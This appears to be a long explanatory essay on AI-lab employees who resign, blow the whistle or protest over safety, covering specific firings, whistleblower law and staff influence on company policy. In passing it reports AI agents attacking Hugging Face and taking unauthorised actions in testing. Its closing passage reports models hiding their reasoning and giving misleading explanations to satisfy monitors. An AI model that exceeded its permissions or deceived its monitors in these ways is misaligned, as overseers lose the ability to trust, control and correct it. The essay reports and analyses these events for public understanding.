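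They did confirm the most surprising part of his account, that people who build this technology think it might kill everyone. An outsider could more easily have dismissed that claim from a junior researcher on his last day than from the person in charge of the work, who had nothing obvious to gain by saying it was going badly. His estimate wasn't unusual either. As Nolan notes, a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the organisation AI Impacts found that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

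An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and built models "with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". According to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Amodei, now its chief executive, went further, saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. paddo concluded that the disagreement had never been about the facts, which is nearly right. Coxon and Amodei agree that the technology is extremely dangerous, but they disagree about what would happen if a careful company stopped building it, which no one has observed.

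It reflects well on Anthropic that Hubinger could write this and keep his job. But when a company's leaders agree with their critics, the criticism loses some of its force. This happened to George Ball, the in-house critic of the Vietnam War. An important difference is that Hubinger spends his working days on the problem rather than just arguing about it. Whether he is in Ball's position depends on whether Anthropic would delay a model if he told it to.

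### David Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, was much better placed than Coxon to see how safety decisions were made. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the company's main safety policy and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. On 3 October, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

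Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, sees what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. He thought this had worked well for the company, but that the failures were becoming more serious as the models became more capable. He cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He said his former colleagues "try to make good choices", but argued that the job now required "something much closer to perfection the first time" (passage reproduced in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

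He had worked on the problem from inside OpenAI. A month before his departure became known, he wrote publicly that a great deal at the company was changing every day, but that he couldn't tell whether this was fast enough, as Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reports. In his essay, he said he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but that the company moved so fast that this was nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

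He proposed running AI companies more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one human error can't cause a disaster (Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). "AI companies don't know how," he wrote, "but other people do." This is more persuasive about planning than about getting things right the first time. Aviation became safe partly through decades of investigating crashes, which killed thousands of people. Its experts can teach AI companies how to check each other's work and prepare for mistakes, but they can't tell them which failures to expect from a new kind of system.

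OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had paused some training over the summer, and on 28 August it began training a significantly more powerful model, while the industry was still coming to terms with the attack on Hugging Face. Both facts are consistent with the company's statement and with Robinson's view that it mainly reacts to problems after they appear.

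### What the cases have in common

The table sets out the main AI cases. "Unclear" means that the person hasn't said publicly, or not in any detail.

| Who left, and when | Main objection | Tried first | Gave up | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Its approach to safety | Mostly private | Their posts at OpenAI | Thanked Amodei |
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | The dangers of AI, rather than Google's conduct | Unclear | His post at Google | Said it remained committed to responsible AI |
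| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products had come before safety | Arguing with the leaders | Leadership of his team | Altman agreed there was more to do |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Unclear | Leadership of his team | He made no specific accusation |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Unclear | Her research post | Promised that advertising wouldn't affect answers |
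| Kalinowski, OpenAI, March 2026 | The Pentagon deal | Unclear | Leadership of robotics | Altman had called the deal's appearance "sloppy" |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | The race itself | Moving to a lab he thought safer | Unvested shares and a career in AI | Amodei mostly agreed |
| Robinson, OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Safety by trial and error | Drafting policy and expressing doubts | Leadership of safety reporting | Said that it pauses when it needs to |

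None of these people left mainly because the company had broken a law or a clear written rule. Hitzig and Kalinowski could each point to a particular decision. Leike, Coxon and Robinson objected to pace and priorities, which rarely change in an obvious way on any single day. This may be why Leike argued for so long before he left. It also makes such complaints hard for outsiders to assess, since two informed people can disagree about whether the same launch schedule is too fast.

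Several of those who left spoke kindly of the people they had worked with. Kalinowski said she respected Altman, Robinson praised his colleagues, and Coxon thought Anthropic was sincere. They may have been protecting friendships or future jobs. But their kindness also fits the view most of them expressed, that competition and speed were causing capable, well-meaning people to make bad decisions. If they are right, replacing the executives wouldn't help much.

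Where people went next depended partly on what they blamed. Leike thought OpenAI had the wrong priorities, so it made sense for him to join a company whose priorities he preferred. Coxon had already tried that. He came to believe that the problem was the race itself, which he couldn't have escaped by joining another competitor. Rotblat reached a similar conclusion about the bomb and changed his field of research. Moving from one lab to another may be a serious protest against the first lab, but it isn't a protest against building advanced AI.

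OpenAI appears in the table far more often than Anthropic. Its critics will say it treats safety worse, and Leike's experience supports them. But Anthropic is younger, and until 2026 it hired many people who were leaving OpenAI and might otherwise have complained about their next employer too. Anthropic's staff also had shares to lose that were rising rapidly in value. Comparing the number of public resignations would be fair only if we knew how many employees at each company had serious doubts and how free they were to voice them.

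### The people these cases leave out

Everyone in the table explained themselves in public, or at least said something journalists could quote, but most people who leave an AI company don't. Mint lists ten senior people who left OpenAI in 2026 before Robinson, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. These two may have left for a better offer, a rest or a new baby, though their job titles invite speculation. The list also includes the chief revenue officer and the chief marketing officer. It would be wrong to assume that all of these departures were protests, or that none were.

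Public resignations from AI companies are a poor guide to the number of quiet ones. If people at these companies spoke out as rarely as the American government officials Weisband and Franck studied, ten public resignations would imply about 105 quiet ones, but at the British rate they would imply only about nine. Nobody knows which rate is closer for AI companies, and many of those who left quietly would have had no objection to anything.

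People who stay are even harder to count. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter in July 2026 calling for ways to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan, far more than have ever resigned in protest. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it too. Signing a letter takes little courage when an employee's boss has also signed, so the number is better evidence of how widespread the worry is than of how many people would risk anything because of it.

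Leaders can also speak out and stay. RMF24 reports that two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that he was afraid nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and called for a coordinated slowdown and government intervention. He continued to lead research at one of the two companies Coxon accused of racing. Neither case alone shows much about whether AI researchers act on their beliefs.

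Employees who are satisfied with their company's safety work almost never appear in the news, because they have little reason to write essays about it. Some of Coxon's former colleagues presumably think he was mistaken, but a reader who knows only the public resignations would never hear their reasons. An independent body could find out more by confidentially interviewing everyone who leaves the major labs and a random sample of those who stay, but nobody seems to have done this.

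## What happens to employees who speak up?

Evan Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after publicly backing part of Jacob Coxon's warning. But Thiokol shut Roger Boisjoly out of his work even though he had been right about the O-rings. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes the OpenAI account from a letter by members of Congress, which cites The New York Times.

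Public cases don't show how often companies punish people for speaking up. They leave out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, but also those who agreed to stay silent in a settlement when they left, and those whose managers merely stopped inviting them to meetings.

Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, or none, unless a law forbids it. They rarely have to explain a dismissal to outsiders, which is partly why the best-known disputes at AI companies remain unsettled.

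### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. She and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, including the energy the models use and the prejudices they absorb from text on the internet. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google didn't meet her conditions she would agree a date for leaving. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise how the company treated women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and said that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

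Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had submitted the paper too late for the usual two-week review and that it ignored relevant research. Members of her team answered that Google's reviewers often approved papers at very short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

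Gebru and Google largely agree about what they wrote to each other, but disagree about whether "I will leave unless" amounts to a resignation. Google could have negotiated a departure date, so the abrupt ending was its choice, but her ultimatum made it easier for the company to describe it as hers. Employees who tell an employer about a red line should expect the employer to choose when they leave. Ruth took less of a risk by giving her red line to a friend.

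### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a planned "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She flatly denies it. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, write that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.

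The timing is weak evidence of retaliation. A senior person in charge of safety objects to things regularly, so a dismissal at almost any time would come soon after an objection. The accusation against her could be true, and OpenAI could still have treated it more severely because she was inconvenient. To find out, someone would have to examine the complaint and compare her case with similar complaints against executives who hadn't opposed a product. OpenAI would have good reasons not to publish that material, since it would expose both the person who complained and the person accused.

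### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang grew out of an argument about whether people can see what an AI model is thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff can read it for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni co-led a paper urging companies to preserve this way of monitoring models. By the summer of 2026, workers at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason longer while writing down less.

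Whatever else they did, Balesni, Korbak and Wang had all been pressing OpenAI over safety for months. Balesni helped write a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and told colleagues he was worried that METR wouldn't get enough access. He had at least one official reason to be in touch with Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher whom OpenAI later suspected of leaking its secrets, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records. Wang had signed a letter in July calling for slower development.

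On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to The Wall Street Journal, its investigators called in the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. A week later OpenAI summoned them to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

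The three fired employees say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) describe much of the exchange that followed.

| | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has added |
|---|---|---|---|
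| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | Nobody had approved the use of Signal, but this wasn't the only reason for the firings |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked | It had no problem with the access itself |

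On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, denying that they had leaked anything to The Information. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They said they had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They also said they had supported the three in challenging ideas, would keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith, and "have not and do not" dismiss anyone for raising concerns. They didn't say that any of the three was the source of The Information's article. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't describe it.

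In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Wiblin argues that OpenAI's reasons for the firings looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the meetings were simultaneous. He says this left the company's real motive unclear. The differences could be innocent, since investigators who examine three people over one leak may well find three different offences. They are more troubling if the investigators failed to find the leaker and OpenAI then fired people for whatever else had turned up. Wang's case is the hardest to understand. She says she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake, and if OpenAI really had no problem with her access, its complaint must be about something it hasn't described.

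The researchers don't seem certain why OpenAI fired them. Korbak wrote on 8 October that he believed it was for his warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Later that month, Balesni said that part of him wished it had just been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports. In that case, OpenAI would have treated them unfairly without meaning to punish anyone for speaking up.

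### Why outsiders can rarely settle these disputes

Companies often accuse outspoken employees of mishandling information. Google accused Mitchell of it, and in April 2024 OpenAI accused Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who replied that he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outsiders. The accusation is often plausible, because people who worry about safety talk to outside experts more than their colleagues do and so have more chances to break the rules. But it is also convenient for a company that wants to get rid of a critic. The company can say that the details are confidential, and the employee can't publish the document to show that it was harmless without breaking the rule again.

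A company can retaliate against an employee who did break a rule, so it is more useful to ask what happened to other people who broke it. This is why Gebru's team pointed to other papers that Google had approved late.

Suppose that 200 people at a company have used disappearing messages with outsiders, and 20 of them are known critics of its safety work. The company fires three of the 200, all of them critics. If it had picked them at random, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand, so retaliation would look very likely. Now suppose that the company examined only the 25 people who knew a suspected leaker, and that this group included all 20 critics because they are the ones who talk to outside safety researchers. The chance that three people picked at random from the 25 would all be critics is about one in two, so the dismissals would be very weak evidence of retaliation.

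Outsiders don't know which of these situations is closer to the truth at OpenAI. They would need to know how many people the investigators called in, what was on their phones, and who kept their jobs. A court could order OpenAI to produce such records, but a former employee would first need a legal claim and the money and patience to pursue it.

Congress may find out more. Twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman on 29 October what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November but, being in the minority, couldn't force him to reply. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers and appear eager to use them. Their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

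### What colleagues conclude from a dismissal

A dismissal can silence the people who remain even if the company had a good reason for it. An OpenAI researcher who knows only what the company has said in public can't tell whether the offence was using Signal, sharing a proposal or talking to METR too often. To be safe, she will avoid all of them. In their letter, the three said employees no longer knew which activities the company allowed, and that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized". Wang said she feared staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", The Hans India reports.

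Most of the public evidence for this effect comes from the three people OpenAI fired, who have an interest in showing that the firings did harm. The colleagues who contacted them to say they were frightened may not be typical. But frightened employees are unlikely to tell reporters so under their own names. OpenAI told its staff in a memo that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, but a precise list of what they may tell an evaluator would probably reassure nervous employees more. Korbak has asked for clear rules like these, and OpenAI could publish them without discussing anyone's case.

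How employees who speak up are treated matters more now that OpenAI has let embedded evaluators in. These evaluators depend partly on staff to tell them where to look, because they can't ask for the records that would reveal a problem if they don't know it exists.

### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have strong reasons to guard their secrets, because other companies and foreign governments would like to know how the best models work. On 13 October American agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, and the Justice Department charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court filing says that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. Alfozan hasn't been convicted.

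The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that employees began warning about lax security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone at the company who could access its code could see the technical details of many projects. Some of those who complained concluded that OpenAI's leaders cared more about keeping up with rivals. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and in August an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on the problem. Tighter rules on information therefore address these employees' concerns, though they alarm other employees.

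Secrecy can also help safety. Someone who reveals that a lab has found a way to make models more powerful and harder to monitor fairly warns the public, but also tells every competitor that the method works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's article "confused" and worried about starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR because it thinks such information is especially likely to leak. An employee may also misjudge what she has found because she sees only part of the company's work, and she can't take back a secret once she has published it.

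These are good arguments for protecting the design of a model, the files that make it run and the details of its security. They don't justify hiding the fact that a company has switched off its monitors or cut a test short. A rival would gain little from knowing this, and the public might badly need to know. Cases like Astra's are harder because the design itself is dangerous. An employee could give the details to someone with the expertise to judge them and a duty to keep them secret, such as a government safety institute, but she would first need to know that the law allowed it.

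### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but a company that trains a dangerous model too quickly, or tests it badly, may not have broken any law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only from government employees. Private employees are protected when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. Most state laws also require a legal violation, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation.

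The open letter that Daniel Kokotajlo and 12 others published in June 2024, known as "Right to Warn", asked AI companies to fill this gap voluntarily by committing to four principles:

- The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid people to criticise it over risks, or take away their vested equity for doing so.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
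- It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A company has most reason to resist the fourth principle, because it lets the employee decide when the other channels have failed. But the letter also says that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it before going public. So a company that dislikes the fourth principle can make it less relevant by setting up such a process, which is the second principle.

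OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Such channels can be useful, but they may offer little anonymity in a specialised team. If only four people know that a test ran without monitoring, a manager who receives an anonymous complaint about it knows that one of those four sent it. A hotline also isn't much help if the complaints go to the executives who approved the test, which is presumably why the letter asked for an independent organisation to receive them as well.

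### Three laws and one disclosure

California has since passed a law, SB 53, that covers some of these warnings. It took effect in January 2026 and protects employees of frontier AI companies who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers able to act. It covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53, and the largest companies must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

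The European Union's general whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to show that it acted for another reason, which would help employees a great deal in disputes like the three at Google and OpenAI. But the directive works through the national law of each member state, so an employee in Dublin has a much stronger claim than one in San Francisco.

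The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further than SB 53. It would cover reports of security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that former employees and contractors could use it and would have six years to bring a claim. However, Sayidali and colleagues say that the protection for contractors came in a later version, which Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

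In late September Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent. It was still pending on 5 November. If Congress passes neither version before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

Suppose Ruth learns that her company switches off its monitors at weekends so that tests of its AI agents finish on time. The agents have internet access, and she fears that one will break into another company's systems. She thinks a break-in could cause $50 million in damage but doesn't expect anyone to die. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and the company's published safety policy doesn't mention monitoring during tests. Tom, a contractor who maintains the servers, was the first to notice that the monitors were being switched off. The table shows how each law would probably treat a report from either of them.

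| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | US bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover Ruth? | Yes, because assessing risk is part of her job | Yes, if she works in the EU | Yes |
| Does it cover Tom? | No | Yes, if he works in the EU | Yes, on Legal 500's reading |
| Is the danger serious enough? | No, since $50 million is far below $1 billion | Only if she has reason to think it breaches the AI Act | Probably |
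| Can she go to the government? | Not safely under this law, because the danger is too small | Yes, if the breach is arguable | Yes |
| Can she go to a journalist? | No | Only in limited cases, such as imminent danger or no proper response to an earlier report | Probably not |

Ruth would have stronger legal protection in California if her company's policy had promised to monitor every test. SB 53 requires the largest companies to follow the safety policies they publish, so she could then report the gap as a breach, however much or little damage was likely. Employees therefore have another reason to care when a company makes its promises vaguer, because a vaguer policy is harder to break and leaves them with less that they can report under the law's protection.

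Congress could also weaken California's law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a draft federal law that would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, one of the draft's Democratic sponsors, has been reworking the main safety bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. A future compromise could leave Ruth with either more protection than she has now or less.

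None of these laws would clearly have protected Korbak and Balesni for talking to outside safety researchers. The laws mostly protect reports to managers and public officials, and the EU's exceptions for going public are narrow. The two men could have relied on the concerns they raised inside OpenAI, but they would still have had to show a link between those concerns and their dismissal. A law could close this gap by letting employees report dangers in confidence to approved independent evaluators, much as the "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to do.

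## Do employees' objections change what AI companies do?

The law gives people like Korbak and Balesni little protection, but employees can still influence a company that would struggle to replace them. Very few people know how to improve the most advanced AI models. In 2025 competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

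### What a threat to leave is worth

Suppose Ruth and 39 colleagues ask their company to delay a release by a month so that outsiders can test the model. The delay would cost $300 million. Each researcher who left would cost $50 million in hiring, lost time and help to a competitor. If managers expect two of the 40 to leave, refusing would cost $100 million, so they release the model on time. If they expect eight to leave, refusing would cost $400 million, so agreeing to the delay is cheaper. These figures are invented, but they show that researchers can win without resigning if managers believe enough of them would.

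Employees' threats to quit are more believable when they have job offers from rivals, and less believable when they have unvested shares, because managers know everyone's vesting dates. During the crisis over Sam Altman's firing in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and Fortune (2023) credits the threat of a brain drain with ending the crisis.

Managers may believe a threat to quit and still refuse the demand behind it. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, chief technology officer of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and two colleagues told its chief executive, Mira Murati, that they disagreed with the company's direction and might leave. They wanted Zoph to make all the technical decisions. Two days later she fired him, and within hours all three had signed offers to rejoin OpenAI, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*. Murati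 cited his performance and conduct, while Zoph says the company fired him only after learning that he was leaving.

They found new jobs almost instantly. A researcher who resigns over a risky model and quickly joins a competitor hurts her old employer, but the competitor gains her skills.

An objection that few people hear about puts hardly any pressure on a company. Before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn about poor monitoring. The employees said the company added no new security measures in response (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). Two people could do little to make a late release look less damaging to the company than an on-time one, and most of their colleagues probably never heard about the exchange.

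### Google and Project Maven

The industry's best-known staff protest took place at Google in 2018, over the company's contract with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that the company should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About a dozen employees resigned.

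That June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company wouldn't renew the Maven contract when it ended the following year. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later, Pichai published the AI principles that ruled out weapons. Academics and journalists had criticised the contract too, but they were largely joining an argument that Google's employees had started, so it seems fair to credit the staff with ending Google's part in Maven.

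The Google employees who protested got less than they had asked for. Google let the Maven contract expire instead of cancelling it, and its AI principles still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity and training. The protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, and Palantir, a data-analysis firm, later built a much larger system under the Maven name.

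Google's AI principles affected at least one later decision. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit them. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway. When Google removed its pledge on weapons in 2025, employees who had helped win it had no formal power to block the change.

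### The letters about military use

In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter. They asked their leaders to hold to the two limits Anthropic was defending, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Acting together made sense because the Pentagon could otherwise turn to whichever company gave way first.

OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. It said the agreement ruled out both uses, and after several days of criticism it strengthened the wording on surveillance. Its employees may have helped bring about the change, but customers and commentators were also complaining. Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of robotics, still objected strongly enough to resign.

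The letter supported a position that Dario Amodei had already taken, so it doesn't explain Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic's own researchers seem to have had more influence after the clash. Curi reports that they complicated the company's later efforts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon. Officials who negotiate with an AI company may now have to consider what its scientists, as well as its chief executive, will accept.

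### "Pacing the Frontier"

More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026, and the total later reached 1,386. Jasmine Wang, who signed it while at OpenAI, described it as asking the American government to pace AI development. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that the signatories made up about 8–10% of all frontier lab staff. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to the company after it fired them, that 394 people at OpenAI signed.

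OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. Nolan writes that they did so partly in response to the rising concern expressed in the letter, and while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. The incidents were probably the bigger cause, and the pauses might well have happened without the letter. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July, which gave the signatories and the executives the same reason to worry.

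The letter's signatories wanted a way to slow the whole industry, but each company only stopped some of its own work for a limited time. PBS reports that in September Anthropic was promising to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which lets Anthropic decide when the two conflict. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily stopped training some systems and delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet internal safety standards, according to Inc. Russia. These are real sacrifices, but a company can end this kind of pause whenever it likes.

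Staff had a clearer effect on the language of the debate. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing", which the letter made popular. Amodei, who had signed it, then called his own proposal *We Must Pace the Frontier*. People who want different things, from a few weeks' delay to an international agreement, can all support "pacing". That makes it easier to collect signatures, but also easier for a company to claim it has done what the signatories wanted.

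### OpenAI's lobbying and Greg Brockman's money

The best-documented case of staff influence in 2026 concerned politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), but some of Brockman's employees wanted such rules.

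At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post on the subject for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In the post, OpenAI said that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that it didn't direct the group or "have visibility into their operations" (quoted in Gizmodo).

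Some employees were pleased. One said they could now show the post to congressional staff as proof that no outside political group spoke for the company. But the post left out that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs a nonprofit affiliated with the group, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and the group deny that the company ever gave it money. The staff had won a public statement that required little of OpenAI, and they couldn't easily check whether it was complete.

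Seven current employees then gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules, to counter Brockman's money, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given, so it could hardly change an election on its own. But some staff felt strongly enough about opposing their president to spend an average of about $31,000 each.

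At the end of September Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million. He told staff in an internal message that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. Executives rarely put such a reason in writing, so this is unusually direct evidence that staff influenced the decision, though Brockman also had some reason to tell them he had listened. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited progressives who had worked to make the group toxic. Both explanations may be true, because outside objections made the donations more embarrassing for employees.

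Leading the Future kept the first $25 million despite the victory, and Brockman said only that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". Reuters found that three weeks later the group was spending millions on at least 48 races for Congress.

OpenAI changed its positions on state laws over the same months. Employees had said they were disappointed that it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger Illinois bill, SB 315. Later, at the last minute, it backed a California bill on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped push the company in this direction. OpenAI replied that it welcomes internal debate, but that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology".

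Leading the Future's behaviour gives some reason to think that staff weren't the main cause. It endorsed New York's AI safety law after spending millions to oppose the law's sponsor, and its nonprofit affiliate endorsed SB 315 after the bill had passed. OpenAI's researchers had no direct influence over either group. A change in the political climate could have led both groups and OpenAI to shift, and sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Alternatively, OpenAI may have more influence over these groups than it admits, in which case its staff may have had more effect than they realise.

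The clearest successes for employees' objections are Google's decision on Maven and Brockman's decision on his donation, and neither decision threatened the company's main business. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic of Ruth's petition. Researchers who want a company to stop training its next model are asking for far more and would need to make a much bigger threat.

### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

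On November 24, 2026, Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought some unreleased models couldn't safely be released. In tests, certain models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources said that controlling the models had become difficult and at times impossible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

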